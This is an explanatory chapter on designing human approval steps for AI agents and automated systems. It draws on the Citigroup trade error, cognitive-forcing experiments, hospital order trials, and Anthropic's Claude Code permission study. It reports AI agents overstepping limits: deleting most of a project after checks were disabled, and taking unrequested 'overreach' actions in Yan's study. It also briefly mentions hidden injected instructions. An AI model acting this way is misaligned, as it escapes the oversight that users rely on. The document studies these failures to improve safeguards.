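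Green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The new display put one beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. The consequence screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues used an independent record instead, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. The two studies do not conflict, because the screen's users never saw an incorrect statement, and a summary format that helps people can still reassure them when its content is wrong.

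### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup in London shows how badly a confirmation screen can fail. A trader mistyped an order, and conventional trading software carried it out, with no AI involved. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what the trader saw.

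On 2 May 2022, the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth US$444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software had substituted −1 for the missing price, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

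A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss together without reading them. The warning about the basket's total value (the "wave notional") was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure. It read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down.

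The hard blocks removed US$248 billion of orders. A second pop-up showed the total value of the remainder, about US$196 billion, for final confirmation. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Other controls stopped most of the orders, but the software sold US$1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after entering the order. Citigroup lost US$48 million.

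The first pop-up buried the important warning, and the value field showed a plausible number where data was missing. A better screen could have fixed both problems. It is harder to blame a lack of information for what happened at the second pop-up, which showed the figure in a short table. The intended sale of US$58 million was not shown beside it, and the trader had just dismissed hundreds of warnings, but the notices do not establish why the trader did not heed the figure.

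The FCA criticised the design of the pop-up, but it identified a hard limit on the value of the whole basket as the main protection against an order of the wrong size. Such a limit would have cancelled the order whatever the trader read or clicked. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the firm added one in London eleven days after the error.

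## Requiring effort before the reviewer can confirm

The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings and then accepted a total of about US$196 billion, all by clicking. A company can make confirmation harder by requiring the reviewer to do some work first, such as typing part of the account number. Researchers call it cognitive forcing when a design makes people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

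### Five kinds of effort

Here is how five versions might work for the supplier's new bank account:

| What the manager must do | The thought it is meant to provoke | How she can comply without that thought |
|---|---|---|
| Click "confirm" | Do I want this payment to go out? | Click out of habit |
| Wait ten seconds before the button works | Is there something I should look at first? | Check her phone until the button lights up |
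| Retype the last four digits of the account | Is this the account I meant? | Copy the digits from the screen |
| Write a reason for approving | What is my evidence that the supplier changed banks? | Write "as per email" |
| Choose the right account before seeing the system's choice | What would I do without the system? | Guess, then switch to the system's answer |

The software can detect whether the manager waited or typed something, but not whether she thought about the case. A ten-second wait on each of the company's 10,000 payments would take about 28 hours a year, but answering first can take much longer because the manager has to review the whole case herself. That is the work the company bought the system to reduce.

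### Waiting for the answer, or answering first

Most later work on AI builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people changed the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation, and others used one of three forcing designs. These designs required participants to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or ask for it if they wanted it.

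People using the forcing designs followed wrong recommendations less often than people who received only a recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. A company that chose its approval screen by surveying its staff might therefore reject the version that worked best.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on average, the forcing designs gave more benefit to people with a greater "need for cognition". Psychologists use this term for a person's inclination to take on demanding thinking that nobody requires of them, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes it as a stable personality trait. The people who most need a safeguard against careless review may therefore gain the least from these designs.

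Professionals might tolerate the effort better than volunteers do. The researcher Riva suggests in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, that people in healthcare or law may accept such friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that require it. An accounts manager who has to use her employer's payment software could still do only the minimum it requires.

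Designers can easily misapply the waiting result to an approval gate. Buçinca and colleagues' participants waited before they saw the recommendation, so they had time to form their own view. A request that reads "Pay £18,400 to the account ending 4471" shows the manager the system's answer immediately. If the software then disables the confirm button for ten seconds, she spends that time looking at an answer she already has. To reproduce the original design, the software would have to show her the invoice, the email and both account numbers, and hide which account the system recommends until the wait ends.

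Research on security warnings offers some support for blocking the confirm button. In an earlier study, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when a warning temporarily blocked a risky action. Those warnings also used visual cues to draw attention to the important information, so the delay alone may not explain the benefit.

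Another way to require effort is to hold back part of the AI's explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, people relied less on wrong answers with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full one. Holding information back made people work harder than they needed to. If there is evidence the manager can check quickly, the company should probably show her all of it.

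### Questions about an AI's plan

These early experiments asked people to judge a single recommendation. An AI agent often presents a plan of several steps, and a person can approve a plan that looks sensible without noticing that a step is wrong or missing. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help 214 online participants review AI-written documents.

Each participant reviewed five plans, along with the draft that the AI had written from each one. The tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had put one error into three of the plans, such as a missing step, and carried it over into the draft. After giving a first opinion, the participants went through one of four procedures:

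- **Plain button:** they clicked "Proceed".
- **Assumptions:** they picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it.
- **What if:** they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

They then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, which the researchers checked for any mention of the planted error.

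Ghosh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overreliance between any of the forcing designs and the plain button, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add a question. The only significant difference was between participants who answered the assumptions question, who missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question, who missed the most. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but they showed only that it did better than the what-if question.

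A second analysis in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. It adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and reports these rates of accurate judgments:

| Procedure | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both questions | 42% |
| Plain button | 52% |
| What if | 58% |

In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions question reduced accuracy the most, although it had the highest accuracy in the unadjusted results. Participants also did better on the plans with errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse on them in the unadjusted results. Both reversals could be explained if the analysis had counted wrong judgments as accurate, but the paper labels the figures as accuracy and calls them consistent with the earlier results. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking about assumptions.

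Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of what the questions can do. Some had skipped the plan and gone straight to the draft, and the questions led them back to the steps they had not examined and to the source documents. One participant, who hadn't known where to begin checking, realised that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source document. Forcing should work this way against the weak form of automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence.

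On the invoice screen, the equivalent question would be "What is the system assuming about this email?" The most useful answer is that the supplier sent it. But Ghosh and colleagues' questions had no right or wrong answers, so participants could proceed whatever they answered. If the payment software worked the same way, the manager could write "that the invoice is correct" and still pay the fraudster.

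Participants were again poor judges of which design helped. Those who answered both questions gave the questions higher helpfulness ratings than those who answered only one, but they did not miss significantly fewer errors than participants with a plain button.

### Arguments for both answers

A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may look mainly for reasons to agree with it, an example of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this by making people read the case for the other answer.

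Researchers recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with two possible answers, in subjects most of them were unlikely to know. The participants could consult GPT-4, which was known to get 75% of such questions right, and the researchers told them it was correct most of the time but not always. Half of the participants started talking to the model immediately. The other half first had to read arguments the model had written for each answer.

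Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, which is when the confirmation step is meant to help. Either people did somewhat worse when the model was right, or the improvement was too small to show up across all the questions.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure for an approval gate anyway. Let $g$ be the increase in the catch rate and $\ell$ the increase in the false rejection rate, with $e$ again the share of wrong recommendations. The share of correct decisions then changes by

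$$e g - (1-e)\ell.$$

With 2% of payments wrong, raising the catch rate by 10 percentage points would stop 20 more bad payments a year. If the false rejection rate also rose by only 0.2 points, the company would hold up about 20 more good payments, and the share of correct decisions would not change. The company would still be much better off if each good payment held up required one phone call and each bad payment cost £18,400.

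Another weakness of written arguments here is that the model can argue both that the supplier has changed banks and that it hasn't, but can't determine which is true from the email alone. The manager would be choosing the more persuasive argument when she could call the supplier to check.

Research can even make review worse. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues asked people to check GPT-4's longer answers by searching online, some with guidance from the model on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. A manager who must "investigate" a payment could likewise spend ten minutes reading the real supplier's old emails, find that a fraudulent one matches their style, and become more confident that it is real.

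### Experiments in which forcing failed

An experiment in psychiatry comes closer to the decisions that professionals make. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* suggested delaying an AI's advice or having psychiatrists decide first, but noted that nobody had explored the effects of these strategies in psychiatric care. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) have since reported an experiment on the subject in *Scientific Reports*.

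In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 participants judged the risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. Three forcing designs all failed to reduce the influence of that bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This fits the pattern Buçinca and colleagues found, although they found an average benefit and this experiment did not.

A biased recommendation is probably harder to catch than a wrong carbohydrate count, because a reviewer can check the ingredients of a meal but can't look up whether a patient will become violent. If she has no better evidence than the machine used, making her think longer won't help her correct the recommendation, and may even give her time to find reasons to agree with it.

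Changing the advice seems to have worked better in a related experiment. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts who decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice, but when a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

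This change required no extra effort from the participants. For the invoice, it would mean replacing "Recommended: pay" with "This account number first appeared in Tuesday's email". The two psychiatric experiments differed too much to compare directly, but a company could try this easier change first.

Requiring a written response also did not show an added benefit in a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot designed to steer their choices, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn them as it happened. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without any help, 53.7% with a timely warning, and 63.0% with a warning that also required a written response.

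The written-response group's results did not differ significantly from those of either other group. Each group had only about 30 people, so the writing could have helped a little or undone part of the warning's effect. The task also differs from approving a payment, because the warning interrupted participants in the middle of a conversation. The result gives no reason to expect a compulsory "reason" box to improve review much, but the box might still be useful later, when someone investigates what the manager believed.

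A few researchers suspect that requiring effort can backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that it may worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. One possible reason is that a reviewer who completes a demanding step feels she has already checked the recommendation, even if the step had little to do with the error.

### Re-entering the patient's identity

The strongest evidence for making people do more than click comes from hospitals and doesn't involve AI. Doctors who order drugs and tests through electronic records sometimes place an order for the wrong patient. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that a doctor may click the wrong row in a list of similar names, or open another patient's record to deal with an interruption and forget to switch back. In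 one case, a clinician mistook a newborn listed as "MC [male child] Jane Doe" for his mother and ordered psychiatric drugs for him.

*Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of two safeguards against placing orders for the wrong patient, covering about 4,000 clinicians and 900,000 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's identity and had to click to confirm it. A second group had to re-enter the patient's identifying details before placing an order. A control group ordered as usual.

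Re-entry reduced wrong-patient orders by about 41% (95% interval roughly 29% to 50%), and the click reduced them by about 16% (2% to 28%). The click probably helps, though perhaps very little, and re-entry, which took a few seconds of typing, helped considerably more.

Nobody can count every wrong-patient order directly, so the researchers looked for cases where a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and soon afterwards placed the same order for another patient. They phoned clinicians about 223 of these cases, and 170 (about 76%) were wrong-patient orders. The method misses errors that the clinician never noticed, which are the most dangerous. However, the researchers used the same method for all three groups, so the comparison between them is still informative.

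This trial has an advantage over the laboratory studies because its participants were clinicians placing real orders for their patients, with other work to do and good reason to hurry. But even with re-entry, clinicians still made about 59% as many errors as without it.

### Photographs, and barriers that people work around

Hospitals can also address these slips without interrupting anyone, by showing the patient's photograph in the record. Weatherford and colleagues report that two large studies found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record included a photograph. In a simulated clinic, participants also recognised sooner that they were in the wrong record if it had a photograph. A doctor who means to treat an elderly man can see at a glance that the open record belongs to a young woman.

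The two large studies compared orders with and without photographs, but did not assign the photographs at random. Patients without a photograph may differ in ways that make errors more likely. For example, staff may have no time to photograph someone who arrives unconscious, and may also be more rushed when ordering that patient's drugs. The studies are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than Adelman and colleagues' trial. But a photograph takes none of the doctor's time, and a hospital can use it together with re-entry.

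Another barrier against the same slip, limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time, did not reduce wrong-patient errors in a randomised trial and several other studies. US guidance had recommended the limit to hospitals in 2016, after clinicians had reported staying in the wrong record following an interruption. Clinicians who needed two records at once also found ways around the limit, such as using a colleague's log-in or giving orders verbally. The revised guidance no longer recommends it.

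Barcode checks have a similar loophole. Hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband, and staff scan it before giving treatment. In one analysis, facilities with electronic identification had less than a third of the usual rate of blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. But the software also accepts a scan from a copy of the wristband, so a nurse can complete the step away from the bedside without checking who is in the bed.

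A slow confirmation step could likewise push the accounts manager into lending a colleague her password.

### A drug alert that was almost impossible to override

A company could respond to careless clicking by making approval very difficult. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested something close to this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert was meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Doctors should usually avoid this combination because it can cause serious bleeding.

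The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a group that received an alert that was nearly impossible to bypass or to a control group that did not. Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases with the alert, compared with 14% in the control group. This was a very large change in behaviour, given how often doctors override ordinary drug alerts.

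The trial nevertheless ended early because the alert had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. The combination is usually a bad idea, but some patients need it, and an alert strong enough to stop most of the inappropriate orders also delayed treatment for some of these patients.

The alert raised both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, as those terms were used for the invoice gate. The researchers' main measure showed that clinicians changed their orders, but it could not by itself show that each change was good for the patient. A payment gate that stopped four times as many transfers could look equally impressive, even if most of the stopped transfers were to genuine suppliers.

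A late payment is usually less serious than a late antibiotic, so an accounts department can use a stronger barrier than a hospital. It still needs an emergency override, or the manager may decide that the only way to pay a supplier who urgently needs the money is to bypass the barrier.

### Slips and errors of judgment

A company might respond to the re-entry trial by making its manager retype account numbers, but whether this would work depends on the kind of error. A person makes a slip when she means to do the right thing but does something else, like the doctor who orders a drug in the wrong record. She makes an error of judgment when she does what she means to do but is wrong about the situation.

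Let $T$ be the correct account or patient, $I$ the one the person intends, and $S$ the one on the screen. Retyping from memory can reveal a difference between $I$ and $S$. The two kinds of error look like this:

$$\text{slip: } I = T \neq S, \qquad\qquad \text{error of judgment: } I = S \neq T.$$

If a doctor has opened the wrong patient's record and the software asks her to type identifying details, she recalls those of the patient she is treating, and the mismatch with the screen can alert her. Retyping works here because she already knows the right answer and only needs a reason to compare it with the record.

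The manager who believes the fraudster's email intends to pay the fraudster's account, so if she types its number correctly, it will match the screen. Typing might make her look at the number for longer, but she can't tell from the number who owns the account.

Retyping would suit the Citigroup error much better, because the trader knew how much the sale should be worth but could click "OK" beneath the wrong total without comparing the two. If the software had required the trader to type the expected value into an empty field and had checked it against its own calculation, it would have caught the mistake immediately, provided it had the prices it needed.

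Requiring effort before confirmation is less likely to catch errors, even slips, at an approval gate for AI recommendations than in a hospital ordering system. The doctor has decided what to order before the software questions her, but the accounts manager often has no payment in mind until the AI system proposes one, so she may have nothing to compare with the screen. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight to Boston on Thursday can notice if it has chosen Friday, but she would not necessarily notice a hidden consequence. In Hossain and colleagues' example of the agent that sends raw invoice data to an auditor, the user could retype the auditor's address correctly and still miss the error, which was in the attached file.

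The manager's typing becomes more useful if the account number comes from somewhere other than the screen. The software could hide the new number and leave an empty field. The manager would then call the supplier on the phone number already on file, ask for the account details and type in what she hears. The software would compare her entry with the account number from the email and block the payment if they differ. Her effort would now go into checking the account number, which would expose the fraud if she did it properly. But she could still copy the number from the email, and the software would find a match.

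## How often to ask

A manager can easily make one careful phone call to a supplier about a new bank account. If the payment software sends her 40 requests a day and nearly all of them are fine, she may stop calling. Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, limits how much a company can gain by adding confirmations, because each new request can make her less careful with the others. Requiring effort before she can confirm also makes each request take longer, which is another reason to keep the number down.

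### Getting used to a prompt

Security researchers knew about this problem before anyone built AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce people's attention. Someone may read the first browser warning she sees. If she continues and nothing bad happens, she has some evidence that the warning doesn't matter. After twenty warnings, she may recognise the box by its shape and press the usual button before reading the text, even if this warning is serious.

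Some of this decline is reasonable. If 2% of payments are wrong, the manager is right to expect the next one to be fine. But she can't tell from the error rate which of the next 50 is wrong, and the fraudster's payment appears on the same screen as the rest.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

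These people still reacted to apparent risk. About three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to divide attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but the fraudulent payment looks like an ordinary invoice. The answers are also self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. The respondents were recruited through professional contacts and social media.

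### What an override rate can show

Hospitals have decades of experience with frequent warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn her about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug, and she can usually override the warning. An older review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

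It is tempting to conclude that the clinicians were careless, but the rate alone can't show this. Let $e$ be the share of alerts that should change the order, $c$ the share of those alerts that the doctor heeds, and $f$ the share of the other alerts that she heeds unnecessarily. Her override rate is

$$1 - ec - (1-e)f.$$

If 5% of alerts should change the order, a doctor who judges every alert correctly would override 95% of them. So would a doctor who heeds one alert in twenty at random, but she would miss nearly all the real problems. To tell these doctors apart, the hospital has to find out which alerts they overrode.

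Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* and heard about overrides that were clearly correct. In one example, staff had recorded itching, a common side effect of opioids, as an allergy. Whenever a doctor ordered an opioid, the software warned of an allergy, and the doctor had to state again that it wasn't a real one. A member of the hospital's information systems staff considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time.

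Alerts can help even when clinicians override most of them. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of the studies also failed to meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and few reported what happened to patients.

Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large health system in which pop-up alerts for inpatients appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. Staff spent an average of about five seconds on each alert, which is enough to dismiss a familiar false alarm but rarely enough to reconsider a prescription.

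Khan and Schnipper's interviews also help explain why hospitals accumulate so many alerts. Committee members described pressure to add alerts after a safety incident or to satisfy a regulator, and staff seldom found time to review or remove old ones. Each alert protects the person who requested it against one kind of mistake but takes up the attention of the clinicians who receive it. A finance director who responds to one fraud by requiring confirmation of every payment creates the same problem for the accounts manager. However, most of the clinicians Khan and Schnipper emailed didn't reply, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

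### One dangerous command in each session

To measure the catch rate, researchers need requests they already know are wrong. Anthropic ran such an experiment before it changed how Claude Code, its AI agent, asks for permission. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask the user to approve many of these commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated check by default on several of its plans. In October, it announced it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

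Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. This was a seeded error, a known wrong request placed among real ones. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

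The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that the check allowed. The rest of the joint table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
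| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both and stopped a command whenever either objected, it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

A second reviewer is most useful if she catches what the first one misses. Here, people caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too.

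The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate did not change. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not say whether the position of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, part of the fall could have another cause. For example, testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth one, so the later group could contain more careless people.

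### How far the experiment carries

With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so chance is a minor concern. A more important one is that Anthropic designed the study, chose the dangerous commands and published the results while justifying a change to its own product. An independent team might have chosen commands that were harder for the check to catch, or given people more information about them.

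The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a month of her own work might read more carefully than someone paid to complete a session. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The figure for ordinary users could therefore be higher or lower.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check wrongly rejected ordinary commands in the experiment, so the catch rates don't show how well either distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic does report that the check refused at least one command in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But a count of refusals, like a count of overrides, doesn't show how many were correct.

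An earlier experiment suggests that the rarity of unsafe requests may matter a lot. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests even when they saw only a short description of each. Half of their requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. But the mix of requests at a real company's approval gate will usually be closer to the mix in Anthropic's test.

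Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions involved real projects, which is an advantage over the experiment. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a setting at random, so the groups may have been doing different work. The figures also describe only flagged sessions.

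The experiment is good evidence that people who routinely approve commands can miss most of the dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who can get information the software doesn't have. The testers had to judge a command from its text, whereas the accounts manager can call the supplier, which may reveal a fraud that no check of the email and invoice could detect.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

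In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single actions by reflex. They may well do so, but the 3% figure doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also reject 3% if that was the share of actions that were unwanted. Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence of poor review, because the researchers knew which command was wrong.

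The 39% figure at least shows that users are willing to reject a plan. A plan appears before the agent has done the work, and it describes the work in terms the user probably understands better than code. Rejecting it also takes little effort, since the agent can propose another.

But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety. A user who wants a blue button will reject a plan for a green one but may miss a step that deletes her data. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study often missed errors planted in an AI's plan, even though their task was to review it. The 39% therefore measures how often users want something different, and nobody knows how many dangerous plans they approve.

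A company could still ask for approval of a whole plan, rather than each action, in some cases. The accounts manager might approve a plan to pay 30 invoices to the accounts already on file and hold any invoice with new bank details. The software would then ask her only about the exceptions. This would work only if the software enforced the plan, because an agent can run into something new after she approves it, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a supplier's note.

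### Escaping the prompts

People can stop the prompts by giving a standing permission, which lets later actions of the same kind go ahead without a request. Many coding agents offer one beside the ordinary "yes" button. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requests permission to run a short script and offers not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. If the user accepted the offer, she would approve far more than this one edit, because the same command can alter many other files.

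These permissions are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that counts these users as human reviewers is wrong about how much review its safeguard provides.

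Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files, including by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. Failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without confirmation prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). One user turned off the protection against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

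The 80 reports show that automatic approval can lead to serious damage, but they don't show how much of it permission prompts would have prevented. These reports make up 28% of the collection, which is close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. The two figures come from different products and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that automatic approval is harmless. Estimating the added risk would require a count of the sessions that went well, which public reports can't provide.

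A standing permission can also be broader than the person granting it realises. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too. The researchers also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. If the payment software learned from the manager's clicks, it could turn a month of careless Friday-afternoon approvals into a rule that her company never chose.

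### Letting people write the rules in advance

Users might do better if they calmly decided what the agent could do before it started work. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

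One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
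|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Model passes some to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the second group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

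The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until an action came up. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, but they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

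It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved more when asked. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's study cannot test this. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. "Overreach" is a looser standard than "error", since it can include things the user is glad to have, such as $12 travel insurance that she didn't request. Even so, a company should not count "ask me" as a limit on the agent, because it only postpones the decision until the user is busiest.

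### A rule for when to ask

A company can decide whether a request is worth making by comparing what it expects to gain and lose. Zhou and colleagues, whose work on longer tasks comes below, credit the researcher Horvitz with an early version of this approach, which used expected benefits to decide when software should step in. For an approval gate, the company should ask if

$$e\,c\,L > R + (1-e)\,f\,D.$$

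As before, $e$ is the chance of error, $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the false rejection rate. $L$ is the loss the company avoids by stopping a wrong action, $R$ is the cost of the review, and $D$ is the cost of stopping a correct action.

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong and the manager catches 80% of them. Each review takes three minutes and costs £1.50. She also wrongly stops 5% of good payments, each of which costs £20 in phone calls and delay. The average cost of asking is then £1.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 × £20, or £2.48 per payment. For the £18,400 payment to the supplier's new account, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × £18,400, or about £294, so the company should ask. For a £50 order of stationery, the expected benefit is only 80p, so it should not.

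The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Smallest loss that justifies asking |
|---|---|
| 80% | £155 |
| 17% | £729 |
| 5% | £2,480 |

The last two rows use the rates from early and late in the sessions of Anthropic's testers. These rows probably overstate the thresholds, because a manager who has stopped reading also spends less time on each payment and rejects fewer good ones. But the company gets little from a careless click, even if it costs almost nothing.

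There are two ways to avoid asking, each based on a term in the rule. If the company can undo an action, $L$ is small, and one review at the end may be enough. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary arrangement, with the same 99% success rate. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. The same reasoning applies to a payment that the bank can't recall.

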